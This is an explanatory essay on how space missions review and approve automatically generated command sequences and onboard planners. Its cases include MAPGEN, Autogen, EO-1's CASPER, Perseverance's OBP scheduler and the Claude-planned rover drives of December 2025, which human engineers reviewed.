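After a normal visit, Webb runs a script that puts each instrument into a common, known end state for the next visit. If a visit runs too long, another script first makes the instruments safe and then prepares them for use.

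Some effects still carry over from one visit to the next. The data recorder gets fuller, and the wheels that turn the telescope build up momentum. Planners order the visits so that this momentum roughly balances out, but a skipped visit can upset the balance. Webb's program therefore checks the recorder and the momentum before it starts new work.

Time limits prevent endless waits and keep down the number of paths a sequence can take. Webb's search for a guide star has to end after a few attempts, whereas a loop that retries until it succeeds has an unlimited number of possible paths.

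Nesting, or putting branches inside other branches, can greatly increase how much people have to write and review. Ten two-way branches in a row have 1,024 possible paths, but people need to write only 20 alternatives. If every alternative contains another branch, down to ten levels, people have to write and review 1,024 separate endings. With only two levels, there are four. Webb's visit files have a fixed structure of groups, sequences and activities, which limits how complicated they can become.

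Reusable blocks let a team do much of the review in advance. Webb's weekly plan mostly names scripts that engineers have already tested and supplies values for them, so reviewers have to check the values each week but don't have to examine the logic again. If an observation fails because an astronomer gave the wrong coordinates, STScI won't repeat it.

Engineers can test every branch of a script only in a simplified setting. Webb's engineers first run all the paths on a simulator that returns the correct telemetry for each command. They then test the scripts more realistically, with simulators of the other flight software. The team doesn't have the resources to test thousands of possible failures at this stage, so it concentrates on normal operations and recent changes.

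Problems between subsystems can get past both stages. In December 2022, Webb had five anomalies in 15 days that stopped its science work. Arvai and colleagues trace them to software and configuration problems where the scripts, the pointing systems and real-time commanding interacted. One lesson they draw is that people who have commanded the telescope directly should return it to a precisely defined state before the scripts resume. The team has also resisted adding fault management to the scripts, to keep them simple.

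### Why this is not planning

An event-driven sequence already contains the actions. Events determine only when those actions run and which branches the spacecraft follows, whereas an onboard planner chooses or schedules activities itself.

Suppose one of Webb's visits fails and the next can't start for three hours. A one-hour visit later in the list would fit into the gap, but the onboard program can't move it forward, although some onboard planners can reorder activities this way. Similarly, if the camera mast skips rock A, it can't use the ten minutes saved to observe a third rock unless someone wrote that option into the sequence.

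An event-driven sequence can still surprise people. In June 2023, Webb fired its thrusters to reduce the momentum in its wheels during a gap of 5 hours and 35 minutes between visits. Nobody had scheduled the firing, and it was the only one of its kind reported by May 2025. But engineers had written the rule that triggered it, including the momentum limit and a minimum interval between firings to save fuel. They could have tested that rule before launch without knowing when or whether Webb would use it.

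## Will mission teams send commands that a machine wrote?

Engineers wrote the rule behind Webb's unscheduled thruster firing, and people write every branch of an event-driven sequence. But mission teams have also sent commands written by software since at least the mid-2000s.

Who writes a command is a separate question from whether anyone checks it before it runs. A person wrote the faulty change to SOHO's gyro procedure, and nobody outside the operations team reviewed it. By October 2022, the program ArmSketch had written most of Perseverance's arm sequences, which still went through the mission's checks before transmission. AutoNav, however, picks a path on Mars that no reviewer has seen.

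### MAPGEN and the plan that nobody could explain

When Spirit and Opportunity landed in January 2004, engineers used a program called MAPGEN to build each day's activity plan. Bresina, Jonsson and colleagues explain in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN* that MAPGEN added automated planning to APGEN, a JPL plan editor that could point out problems in a plan but not help fix them.

Scientists deliberately requested more observations than the rover had time or energy for. An engineer, the Tactical Activity Planner, then used MAPGEN to fit in as many as possible. The software enforced the rules throughout, so if the engineer moved one activity, MAPGEN shifted any others that depended on that activity. It also added supporting activities, such as heating. Ari Jonsson, one of the developers, said in SpaceNews that people could still make the key decisions while MAPGEN applied the rules uniformly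 to both rovers.

The engineer could choose how much of the planning to hand over:

| Operation | What the engineer chose | What MAPGEN did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan all | Nothing more | Built a whole plan from the requests and their priorities |
| Plan selected goals | A group of requests | Fitted them into the existing plan |
| Place selected goals | One activity and a rough time | Placed it as close to that time as the rules allowed |

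"Plan all" worked well and scheduled nearly as many observations as possible, but engineers rarely used it. They had to "understand, defend, and sign-off on" the plan, because they presented it at an approval meeting where scientists and mission specialists criticised it. In early tests, the engineers found a fully automatic plan too difficult to analyse in the time available.

Part of the difficulty was that MAPGEN made some choices only to satisfy a rule. For example, a flight rule might forbid moving the arm during a drive. MAPGEN had to put one before the other, and the order could be arbitrary. The plan obeyed the rule, but an engineer asked why the drive came second had no good answer. Most engineers preferred to add a few requests at a time. The finished plan was often similar to the automatic one, but they had seen how it was built.

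A plan could also obey every rule and still be poor. Scientists could require three images of the atmosphere to be taken 30 minutes to six hours apart, but could not tell MAPGEN that they preferred the widest possible spacing. The approval meeting was therefore useful even when the software had enforced all the rules.

MAPGEN was also bad at explaining why it could not fit an activity into the plan. Its explanation was a set of conflicting constraints, which could number in the hundreds. During planning, only the software's developers used these explanations. The developers later made the explanations about ten times shorter, which could still leave dozens of constraints for an engineer with a deadline.

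Because MAPGEN always kept the plan free of violations, it had no good way to handle a waived rule. Its developers designed a way to switch rules off temporarily but never had the chance to build it. Barrett and colleagues warn that planning tools can become much less useful if they treat every flight rule as absolute.

MAPGEN produced a schedule of activities, which still had to be turned into commands. By 2009, engineers were loading the schedule into a spreadsheet and adding notes for commands that MAPGEN did not model, including housekeeping. A script turned the annotated schedule into the master sequence and submasters, which engineers then inspected. The team reviewed the schedule, the individual sequences and the combined load at separate meetings. The final simulation had to check the flight rules again because people had added commands after MAPGEN enforced them.

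### Autogen and JPL's automated schedulers

A script called Autogen wrote command files that JPL sent to spacecraft. Tech Briefs reported in 2007 that JPL used it for the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter and several other missions. Autogen also wrote matching files for the ground stations of the Deep Space Network.

Engineers gave Autogen a model of how the spacecraft should behave in each phase of the mission, such as the cruise to Mars or aerobraking. Scheduling algorithms then added commands to the sequence in layers, and users could adjust the result through configuration files. Autogen cut the time needed to prepare a sequence from weeks to hours and required far fewer people. It also eliminated many of the errors common in sequences built by hand, although Tech Briefs gives no error counts.

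In some mission phases, Autogen also ran SEQGEN, the program that predicts the effects of commands and flags rule violations. Tech Briefs does not describe who reviewed the finished files. With such a generator, engineers can test the model and algorithms thoroughly once and then concentrate on the inputs for each new sequence. But a mistake in the model can appear in every sequence that relies on the model, and SEQGEN will not detect it if its own model contains the same mistake.

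JPL has also used automated schedulers on the ground for several other missions. *Simple Planner on Mars2020: General Overview* (Moffi, Chien and colleagues, 2024) lists the Earth satellites EO-1 and NISAR, the European comet orbiter Rosetta, and three instruments on the International Space Station. An automated scheduler uses a model of the spacecraft's actions, states and resources to search for a plan that achieves given goals within the safety and resource limits. When the scheduler runs on the ground, people can check the sequences it produces before transmission, whereas on board its plan leads directly to action.

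Automated planning for NISAR was fast enough to help engineers choose operating policies and software designs while they were developing the mission, and it let them prepare plans for several contingencies. The rule checker FRESH also supports NISAR. It leaves some rules for people to consider, whether a person or a scheduler produced the load.

Moffi and colleagues also describe a "lights-out" mode, in which planning is fully automated, but they do not say which missions used it. They report that automated planning is much rarer on board than on the ground. One likely reason is that teams can check a plan made on the ground before they send it. Another is that onboard software has to run on a slow computer and needs expensive testing before anyone can rely on it.

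### The drives of December 2025

On 8 and 10 December 2025 (sols 1707 and 1709), the Perseverance rover followed routes planned by Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. It drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

AutoNav had already been steering Perseverance around obstacles for years. In December, AI also chose the waypoints for the first time. These are the fixed locations where the rover takes up a new set of instructions. Human drivers normally choose them and place them no more than 100 metres apart.

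Claude received ground-slope data and images from HiRISE, a high-resolution camera on the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter. It used these to identify features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that JPL's engineers, working through Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, first supplied data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised the result and revised it. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which JPL originally developed for Spirit and Opportunity.

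The engineers then ran the drive commands through JPL's digital twin of the rover and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables. JPL says this was to make sure that the commands were fully compatible with the flight software. Anthropic reports that the simulation also checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route. Telemetry describes the rover rather than the ground, and a simulation can predict a terrain hazard only if its terrain model contains that hazard.

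The engineers also reviewed the routes themselves and made what Anthropic calls minor changes. Ground-level images showed the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly than orbital images did, so the drivers split the route there more precisely than Claude had. JPL states that the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners, but Anthropic reports that Claude had not seen these ground-level images. Claude could not have made up for the missing images by reviewing its own work.

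The change may have been small, but sand is a serious hazard for a rover. In 2009, Spirit drove into a sand trap and never got out. AutoNav is little help with loose sand that looks smooth unless someone has marked the area as forbidden. A slip limit stops the rover only after its wheels have started to slip.

During the drives, AutoNav still chose the exact path between Claude's waypoints. JPL's animation *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* reconstructs the two-and-a-half-hour second drive. It shows the rover building a height map and comparing several possible paths as it moved.

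JPL's announcement describes the route as created "without the input of human route planners". That is true of Claude's first version at most, since the drivers changed the route before sending it. Anthropic's *Features* page calls it an "AI-assisted drive", which is more accurate.

### Later use in 2026

According to Anthropic, JPL's engineers estimate that using Claude in this way would halve route-planning time. The team has good reason to want this saving. Maimone and colleagues report that 25 members, or 53.2 per cent of the rover's robotic operations team, left between September 2024 and December 2025, and that because of budget cuts, the mission could replace only 40 per cent of them. But the estimate covers route planning, which is only part of a planning day. People also need time to understand a route they did not draw, as MAPGEN's users found with automatic plans.

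The method does not appear to have become routine. In August 2026, *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, 2026) described NASA as still testing an AI tool for preparing the rover's routes. Neither JPL nor Anthropic seems to have announced another drive planned by Claude. The rover had driven more than 45 kilometres by 11 October 2026 (JPL, *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven*, 2026), and the two December drives account for about 1 per cent of that.

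### Could the team have skipped the review?

The December drives are good evidence that a mission can use its existing review process for commands written by an AI model. Claude wrote the commands in a language the mission already used, so the engineers could simulate, correct and send them much as they would a colleague's.

The drives are poor evidence that the review was unnecessary. Reviewers changed the route, so nobody knows whether Claude's original version would have worked. It might have been safe, since drivers also make changes out of caution.

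Two successes would prove little, because even if half of all such routes failed, two in a row would succeed one time in four. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 of Claude's drafts contain a serious error, the team would need about 300 drafts in a row without one. The team could collect much of this evidence without moving the rover, by giving Claude only the data that were available before past drives and comparing its routes with what the rover later found. It could also record every correction that reviewers make to new drafts, and whether the simulator had flagged the problem first.

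The case for checking each output is stronger for Claude than for Autogen. Engineers can read Autogen's algorithms and work out what commands they will produce from a given input, but they cannot do this with a large AI model like Claude. A good route from Claude on one sol is therefore weaker evidence that its next route will be good.

Driving also suits a first trial because AutoNav and the limits on slip and tilt can stop a bad drive before it does much harm. No onboard limit stopped the faulty memory update that eventually led to the loss of Mars Global Surveyor, so success at driving is weak evidence that AI could safely write that kind of update.

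Matt Wallace, who manages JPL's Exploration Systems Office, would like intelligent systems on board rovers, helicopters and drones as well as on Earth. A model on the rover could use the latest ground-level images, which Claude lacked in December. But it could also start driving before anyone on Earth had a chance to check and correct the route.

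## Why is an onboard planner hard to approve in advance?

OBP, Perseverance's onboard planner, is a much simpler program than Claude, but it also settles part of the day's schedule after the reviewers have finished. The case for refusing such a planner has five premises:

1. Approval needs a definite object, and a planner turns one file into many possible days.
2. A simulation predicts one course of events from one starting state, so it covers few of those days.
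3. Many flight rules have conditions that only people currently judge, and nobody will be there to judge them when the planner decides.
4. People who sign for a command load cannot take responsibility for an action they have not seen.
5. One error can end a mission that nobody can replace, whereas the benefit is only some extra work done.

If all five premises hold, a team should choose the actions on Earth and leave the spacecraft to carry them out. Each premise is at least partly true. The one about human judgment is the hardest to answer, and the one about the number of possible days is weaker than it looks.

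### How many different days can one plan lead to?

Under OBP, the actual schedule depends on how long each activity takes, how warm the hardware is and how much charge the battery holds. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) reports that OBP revises its schedule every hour while the rover is awake, and also whenever events differ enough from the plan. In flight, it has run its scheduler between 5 and 55 times a sol, averaging about 16, and each run can change the rest of the day's schedule.

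Suppose a planner may run eight activities in any order. It has eight choices for the first, seven for the second and so on, which gives 40,320 possible orders. Simulating them all at 20 seconds each would take 224 hours, or more than nine days. If the planner may also leave activities out, the number of possible sequences rises to 109,601. These figures don't count the different start times each sequence could have, which are unlimited.

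Activities on a real rover are less free than this. Let three of the eight be observations of rocks beside the rover. The others are a drive, a set of photographs of the new surroundings, and three observations at the new location, one of them of the sunset. A few obvious constraints remove nearly all the orders:

| Constraint added | Orders left |
| --- | --- |
| None | 40,320 |
| The drive comes after the three rock observations | 10,080 |
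| The photographs come after the drive | 2,016 |
| The last three observations come after the photographs | 36 |
| The sunset observation comes last | 12 |

A simulator could run the remaining 12 orders in four minutes.

Hazelrig and colleagues describe similar constraints that reduce the number of possible plans on Perseverance. Three instruments share the camera mast, three more share the end of the arm, and the mast has to stay idle while the arm places an instrument. Most of the cameras need daylight. The team also doesn't send plans with alternative outcomes, so the rover will never drill a rock when the team expects it to drive. The engineers first considered simulating a "multiverse" of possible days before approving each plan. They decided instead to simulate the most likely day and rely on the constraints, the flight software and the fault protection for the rest.

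Reviewers can also approve a set of possible days without reading every one, if they can show that all of them are acceptable. For example, if none of the eight activities uses the drill, no drilling will happen, whatever order they run in. Reviewers already approve boundaries instead of a path for an AutoNav drive.

Each constraint also leaves the planner fewer ways to save time. In *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022), JPL's engineers proposed starting with "accordion" plans, in which activities would mostly keep their order but start sooner when an earlier one finished early, so that the rover could go back to sleep sooner. Such a plan is nearly as easy to read as a fixed sequence, but the planner can do less with it than with a less constrained plan.

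### Does a simulation tell reviewers enough?

Perseverance's simulator, SSim, gives one result for each set of inputs. If the battery holds more charge than predicted, or a picture takes longer, OBP may build a schedule that nobody has simulated. Even a small timing difference can have a large effect. If a drive has to start by 14:00 but the activity before it ends at 14:02, OBP drops both the drive and the photographs planned for the new location.

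Hazelrig and colleagues explain that warming up a device can delay an activity until it no longer fits its permitted window, so OBP drops it. According to Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, if a heated activity has less than 15 minutes of slack, the ground software adds a helper activity that starts 20 minutes earlier, which uses some extra energy.

However, fixed sequences also run into conditions nobody foresaw. Mars Global Surveyor's team had that problem with its last solar array command. Simulations of a fixed plan rely on predicted temperatures too, and if the predictions are wrong, the rover still keeps to its timetable. Reviewers of a fixed plan know the commands and their times, but they can't be sure of the effects.

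An onboard planner (OBP) can act on what the spacecraft measures. Chien gives the example of SHERLOC, an instrument on Perseverance's arm that has a minimum working temperature and a preferred temperature for science. Under the old timetables, the team assumed a cold day and a slow warm-up to be safe, so SHERLOC often operated at temperatures beyond the preferred one. OBP can start the heating later on a warm day, or start the observation sooner if the heating finishes early and the plan allows it.

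This advantage depends on good sensors and good models for interpreting their readings. Hazelrig and colleagues report that OBP's handling of heat includes workarounds for limits in the rover's software and hardware. These workarounds reduce margins in ways that operators cannot see, so the rover's behavior sometimes looks physically impossible.

Teams can also simulate a plan many times under randomly varied conditions, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. The 2022 paper by Gaines and colleagues describes a prototype that does this. The method shows what usually happens but can miss rare problems. If a bad outcome occurs once in 1,000 runs, 300 runs have about a 74 per cent chance of missing it. Reich and Chien report that OBP's testers dropped formal Monte Carlo testing because they had about 500 sols of real plans and flight data to use instead. They add that such testing would have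 been critical if the rover had used OBP from landing.

### What about rules that need human judgment?

When Perseverance landed, people still had to check most of its flight rules. If an engineer decides each day whether a rule's condition holds, the engineer cannot check it again when an onboard planner changes the schedule that afternoon.

People can make many of these judgments before they send the plan, because OBP only decides whether and when to start sequences, such as drives and arm movements, that the team has already written. For example, a driver can decide in advance whether a rock is too tall to drive over, since its height will be the same whether the drive starts at 11:00 or 11:40.

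Conditions that change during the day are still hard to check in advance. A camera direction that is safe at 10:00 may point at the Sun at 15:00. An engineer reviewing a fixed plan has to consider only the scheduled time, but with a planner the engineer has to consider the whole window in which the activity may run, along with anything that may run at the same time. The team can narrow the window until the activity is easy to judge, or encode the condition so that the planner can test it. If the team does neither, the rule goes unchecked for most of the schedules the plan allows.

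People also use judgment to decide what a plan should contain. *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up* (2021), a study of operators' trust in autonomous systems on Mars, describes how scientists who study geology and the atmosphere negotiate with those looking for traces of ancient life. The scientists must also agree with the engineers on how to use the instruments and share the rover's resources. A planner that drops one observation can upset such an agreement without breaking any flight rule.

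JPL's engineers worried that broken promises to the science teams would destroy trust in the planner. So when they combined the time windows of several observations, they allowed only the times that suited every observation. Hazelrig and colleagues report that this felt "draconian", and that the science teams were willing to accept a looser method that should still work 99 per cent of the time.

### Can anyone sign for an action they have not seen?

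People have to approve an onboard planner before its final schedule exists. MAPGEN's users disliked defending a plan that software had built, even though they had the finished plan in front of them.

Nobody can vouch for the details of an action they haven't seen, but they can still take responsibility for its consequences. Mission managers already do this when they approve a command load too long to read in full.

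The signers need good reason to believe that whatever the planner chooses will be acceptable. Much of that assurance can come from examining the planner once, far more thoroughly than anyone could examine a daily load. Parjan and Gaines report that engineers tested OBP's first release against 154 requirements, and found and resolved 57 anomalies. They resolved some by changing the software and others with workarounds, such as a new flight rule for the operators.

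Testing on this scale still leaves errors. *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy* (Chien, 2022) cites a rate of 0.1 remaining defects per thousand lines of code for the space shuttle's flight software, which was checked unusually heavily. A broader survey found 1.4 per thousand. OBP has about 56,000 lines, so it would contain five or six defects at the shuttle's rate and 78 at the survey's. Engineers can rarely prove that no defects remain. A proof may require searching every possible order of events, and there can be far too many for any computer to search. The specification behind the proof may also be wrong.

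A defect in a planner also lasts longer than a mistake in one day's commands, because it is there every sol until somebody finds it. When a planner fails, operators may not know what to do. Hazelrig and colleagues observe that experienced operators recognise a simple command error at once and know how to get back to normal, but a planner's failures are less familiar and harder to prevent. They describe a "sense of helplessness" that people tolerate only because the benefits are large enough.

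Better explanations may help. JPL's CrossCheck program explains the ground scheduler's choices, so the team can question a plan before sending it. Another tool reruns OBP's scheduling code with the conditions recorded on Mars, so engineers can trace each decision and account for what the rover did. This tool can't reassure the person giving approval, because it can only be used afterwards.

### Is the extra work worth the risk?

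When Mars rover teams write fixed plans, they make activity durations long enough that an overrun cancels a later activity in fewer than one plan in 100, according to the 2022 paper by Gaines and colleagues.

*Analyzing the effectiveness of rescheduling and Flexible Execution methods to address uncertainty* (Agrawal, Chi and colleagues, 2021) also puts the resulting under-run on Curiosity at 28 per cent on average. At that rate, an activity with a one-hour slot would finish about 17 minutes early.

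The three estimates of the under-run differ, but all are substantial. The 2022 paper reports that Curiosity's submasters finished more than 20 per cent early on average. Chi, Chien and colleagues (2018), in *Embedding a Scheduler in Execution for a Planetary Rover*, fitted a model to the same data and got 32 per cent.

The 28 per cent does not measure how much of the day Curiosity wasted. In the original study, Gaines and colleagues judged the predicted durations fairly good overall and traced more of the idle time to unused margin and cleanup periods than to prediction errors. Heating predictions were much worse. Over the 19 sols starting with sol 780, the team predicted 11 hours of warm-up heating, and the rover used four.

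Across the study's three periods, which totaled 67 sols, Curiosity had enough spare energy and waking time for an estimated 204 more hours of work, about three hours per sol. A planner could recover only some of this, because it would not give the team fresh data on restricted sols or more time to write commands.

The Perseverance team can mark activities as optional, so that OBP runs them only if there are resources to spare. According to an informal analysis in Chien's 2025 talk, these optional activities added about 7.7 per cent to the rover's other activities over more than 300 sols. Chien thinks OBP contributes more by saving energy, since the rover then needs fewer sols just to recharge.

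Suppose a planner adds 7.7 per cent to the work done in the rest of a mission, but also adds a chance *p* of losing the spacecraft at the start. The expected work is the same with and without the planner when (1 − *p*) × 1.077 = 1, so *p* is about 7 per cent. Few managers would accept anything like a 7 per cent risk of losing Perseverance in return for some extra observations, and with good reason, because the number of activities is a poor measure of a unique rover's worth.

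But whether the gain justifies risking a much larger loss depends on how likely the loss is. If the planner adds a one-in-100,000 risk of losing the mission, the extra work it gets done is easily worth it. Fixed plans can also end a mission, as Mars Global Surveyor's did, so the relevant figure is the difference in risk between the two methods. A planner may even prevent some problems. Hazelrig and colleagues report that flexible scheduling avoided several nuisance faults during a Martian winter. When nobody can estimate the difference well, the danger of losing the mission is a good reason to start with a short trial and limited authority, but a weaker reason never to use a planner.

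### What missions decided

NASA was cautious with Remote Agent, the first substantial AI software to fly in space. It ran on Deep Space 1, a mission for testing new technology, for about 48 hours over two periods in 1999. Remote Agent combined a planner with a program that carried out the plans and another that diagnosed faults. In one test, it concluded that a camera was stuck on, found that its plan would now exceed the power limits, and made a new plan.

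The planner's engineers couldn't read every plan it might produce. Chien's 2022 paper explains that they tested it with automatic checks on its plans, some derived from the planner's own model and others from the flight rules. The flight-rule checks matter more for approval because they did not come from that model. The engineers also used model checking on the program that carried out the plans, and found several concurrency bugs (errors in how parallel processes interact). An anomaly still occurred in flight despite this testing.

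Later missions made different choices about similar software:

| Mission | Proposal | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EO-1 | CASPER, an onboard planner | Accepted for a six-month trial, then used for more than 12 years |
| Spirit and Opportunity, 2007 | AEGIS and CASPER together | AEGIS accepted, CASPER refused |
| Curiosity, during early design | An onboard scheduler | Studied but left out |

EO-1's engineers reviewed more than 80 ways incorrect operation could harm the satellite before they let CASPER control it. CASPER was already in service on EO-1 when the Mars team turned it down, so the team cannot have refused it because it had never flown. However, a rover is harder to plan for than an Earth satellite, and its activities are less predictable.

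The two rover decisions are weak evidence about trust, because Hazelrig and colleagues, who report both, give no reasons for either. Distrust could explain them, since AEGIS only chooses where to point an instrument, while a scheduler can affect everything the rover does that day. But cost, slow computers or a lack of time for testing could explain them equally well.

JPL's recorded reasons for limiting some features of OBP were mainly computing power and the cost of testing. *Onboard Scheduling and Execution for an Autonomous Europa Lander Mission* notes that Perseverance's processor is more than 1,000 times slower than a desktop chip from 2016. In an early design, OBP's scheduler would have run every six minutes and taken up to three and a half minutes each time. The engineers made it run only when needed. They also had it place activities one at a time without reconsidering earlier placements,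 which JPL (2022) acknowledges can make it miss workable schedules.

Another proposed feature would have predicted how long each scheduling run would take, so that OBP could keep less of the old schedule fixed while it calculated a new one. Reich and Chien report that the engineers left it out because the gain did not justify the extra complexity and testing.

Hazelrig and colleagues record one case of distrust: before OBP entered service, the team heard that it would never be used to collect rock samples, because sampling was too complex and risky. Perseverance collected its first sample under OBP about a week after the planner entered service.

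## How are flight rules built into an onboard planner?

Engineers can use a temporal logic formula to check whether a finished list of commands breaks a flight rule. An onboard planner has to apply the rule earlier, while it is still scheduling activities, so engineers write the rule as a constraint on where an activity may go in the plan. Some planners never place an activity where it would violate a constraint. Others start with a plan that contains violations and change it until none are left.

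### Turning a rule into a constraint

The table shows how to translate one rule of each common kind. The temperature rule comes from the invented camera mast, and the others are based on real missions.

| Kind of rule | Rule in English | Constraint in the planner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Required state | EO-1 must not turn while its instrument covers are open | Every turn needs the state "covers closed" from start to finish |
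| Exclusive resource | Perseverance's mast must stay idle while the arm places an instrument | Both activities claim the same resource, which allows one claim at a time |
| Order | EO-1 must not erase its images before it has sent them to Earth | "Erase" needs "downlink" to have succeeded |
| Time window | Spirit must not drive before 08:10 or after dark | A drive must start at 08:10 or later and end before dark |
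| Energy | Perseverance's battery must not fall below a minimum charge | The predicted charge must stay at or above the minimum throughout the plan |
| Temperature | The mast motor must not move when colder than −40 °C | Every turn of the mast needs enough heating beforehand to reach −40 °C |

Several of these constraints depend on predictions. If it gets dark at 18:00 and a drive is predicted to take an hour, the planner will let the drive start as late as 17:00. If the drive starts then and takes 80 minutes, it will continue after dark and break the rule unless something else stops it.

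A translation may also be stricter than the danger requires. On EO-1, the danger is pointing the instruments at the Sun with their covers open. A rule against every turn with open covers is much easier to check, because the planner doesn't have to calculate where the satellite will point. But it also forbids safe turns, such as those EO-1's operators used to make in the Earth's shadow.

The flight software can also limit how flight rules are translated for the planner. Perseverance's team keeps a dictionary that lists what each activity uses and which activities may run together. Hazelrig and colleagues report that engineers had to fit this information into the limited number of resource markers available on board.

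### Earth Observing-1

Engineers began testing EO-1's autonomy software, the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, after the satellite had been in orbit for more than two years. The software searched the satellite's images for events such as volcanic eruptions and floods, and its planner, CASPER, could schedule another observation without waiting for people on Earth.

*Safe Agents in Space* (Tran, Chien and colleagues, 2005) describes how engineers built the EO-1 satellite's flight rules into its onboard planner, CASPER. They first used old mission reports to list the activities CASPER would need to plan, then searched EO-1's operations document for constraints on those activities. Of the satellite's two main cameras, Hyperion could stay on for at most 19 minutes before overheating, and the Advanced Land Imager for 60. The operations team supplied spreadsheets of timing rules. The engineers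 also read the list of onboard fault monitors, reasoning that an acceptable plan should never set one off.

Documents can leave out things that operators do from habit. To find these, the engineers had CASPER plan observations that the satellite had already made, and compared its commands with the ones people had sent. If two commands were in a different order, CASPER's model might be missing a constraint. Operations staff from several specialities reviewed the comparisons and then the model itself.

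CASPER enforced the constraints by repairing its plan. *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of two observations that together need more power than the satellite has. CASPER records a conflict for the period when they overlap. It then tries a change that might remove the conflict, such as moving or deleting one of the observations, and repeats this until no conflicts remain.

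CASPER had 32 megabytes of memory, but a full week of detailed activities would have needed about 224. It therefore planned in detail only about six hours ahead and kept later observations in outline, without checking all the ways their commands might interact.

Two more layers of software checked CASPER's decisions. An executive called SCL (Spacecraft Command Language) turned each planned activity into commands. SCL checked that the satellite was in the right state and had enough power before sending a command, and that the command had worked afterwards. The satellite's ordinary flight software could reject a dangerous command from any source. CASPER and SCL ran on the data recorder's processor rather than the main computer, and operators could block their commands or shut both programs down.

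The review of more than 80 hazards that preceded CASPER's use drew on experts from each of the satellite's subsystems. For each hazard, they considered a safeguard in the operating procedures, CASPER, SCL and the flight software, and the team built every one that took a reasonable effort. Tran and colleagues and Chien and colleagues both print the analysis of the same two hazards:

| Layer | An instrument stays on too long and overheats | Sunlight reaches the instruments |
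| --- | --- | --- |
| Operating procedures | Find the "off" command after each "on" command and check the time between them | Check where the satellite points whenever the covers are open |
| CASPER | Plan "on" and "off" together, within the time limit | Plan turns only when the covers are closed |
| SCL | Time the instrument and switch it off if necessary | Block turns while the covers are open |
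| Flight software | Shut the instrument down | Put the satellite in a safe state if it points near the Sun with the covers open |

The layers catch different failures. If CASPER's plan contains an "off" command at the right time but the command fails, SCL's timer would detect that the instrument was still on.

JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report* describes these safety checks as triple redundant. The flight software's own protection was separate, but SCL's and CASPER's checks were not fully independent, because the engineers generated some of SCL's automatically from CASPER's model. This avoids copying mistakes, but if the model contains a wrong limit, both layers will enforce it.

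An incident on 1 April 2004 shows why a check just before execution is useful. The satellite had to prepare an image before software could analyse it, and SCL reported that the preparation had failed. CASPER had already committed to the first analysis, which was due immediately, and could no longer remove it. SCL blocked that analysis because its precondition was false. CASPER had time to remove a second analysis, due an hour later. The failure report was wrong because of a timekeeping bug in the flight software, but both programs responded correctly to the information available.

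The EO-1 mission adopted the software as its main operations system in November 2004. JPL reports that the mission's annual operating cost fell from $3.6 million to $1.6 million, and attributes about half of the reduction to the software.

### Perseverance's plan file

Perseverance's plan file can list up to 100 activities supplied by operators. Each of these onboard activities names a sequence that people have written and sent to the rover. The plan file adds the information that OBP needs to schedule it:

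- the times when it may run, and how long it should take
- its priority, and whether it is mandatory or optional
- the resources it uses and any heating it needs
- the activities it depends on
- a cutoff, after which OBP stops it

Operators also set limits for the whole plan, such as the lowest permitted battery charge and the charge that must be left for the next plan.

OBP considers only some of the activities at a time, because scheduling them all at once would take too long. As activities finish, others take their place in priority order.

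Dependencies need careful wording. Suppose the rover should photograph its surroundings after a drive. The photographs could depend on the drive in three ways, which Parjan and Gaines describe:

| The photographs require the drive to have ... | If the drive fails | If OBP leaves the drive out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed with success | No photographs | No photographs |
| Finished | Photographs | No photographs |
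| Finished or not been scheduled | Photographs | Photographs |

The last option keeps activities in order, but one missing activity doesn't cancel everything after it. In one test, OBP dropped an activity from the middle of a plan, and the two activities after it still ran.

A dependency can also refer to an activity that doesn't exist, perhaps because someone typed the wrong identifier. OBP treats any such condition as false, even "activity X has not been scheduled", which is true of an activity that doesn't exist. Such a mistake may therefore block an activity that could have run, but it won't cause an activity to start.

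### How OBP builds a schedule

OBP has a scheduler, which decides where activities go, and a controller, which carries out the schedule. The scheduler works as follows:

1. It reads the rover's current state and enters the communication windows and any activities it can no longer change.
2. It takes the activity with the highest priority and finds every start time within the permitted window that satisfies the dependencies, leaves enough power and does not need a resource that is already in use.
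3. It works out the heating the activity would need.
4. It works out when the rover would have to be awake, and checks that the battery would stay above its minimum.
5. If a start time passes all these tests, it places the activity there. Otherwise, it leaves the activity out. It then repeats steps 2 to 5 for the next activity.

The scheduler uses a greedy algorithm without backtracking, so within one run it never moves or removes an activity it has placed, even to make room for another.

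Suppose two one-hour observations both use the camera mast. The more important one may run between 10:00 and 14:00, and the other only between 10:00 and 11:00. OBP places the important one first, probably at 10:00, and then has no room for the other. Starting the important one at 11:00 would have left room for both. The team can fix this by giving the other observation a higher priority or by telling OBP not to start the important one before 11:00.

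Hazelrig and colleagues teach operators to expect that, nine times out of ten, an activity will start as early as they have allowed, even if a later start would save energy. OBP produces imperfect schedules so that it can finish quickly on a slow computer. Reich and Chien report that the engineers designed the scheduler to finish in an estimated 30 seconds or less.

Heating is harder to schedule than activities. A motor takes longer to warm up on a cold morning than in the afternoon, so moving an activity changes how much heating it needs. At some hours the motor needs no heating, and at others the heater can't warm it enough. Two activities that use the same motor close together can share one warm-up. To keep the calculation manageable, OBP divides the day into blocks of about 10 or 15 minutes and assumes a constant temperature in each. It also schedules heating during each activity to keep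 the equipment warm.

The rover uses more power awake than its generator produces, so it naps during the day to recharge its battery. The scheduler adds up the predicted effects of activities, heating and sleep on the battery. If an activity would take the charge below the minimum at any point in the plan, the scheduler must reschedule it or leave it out.

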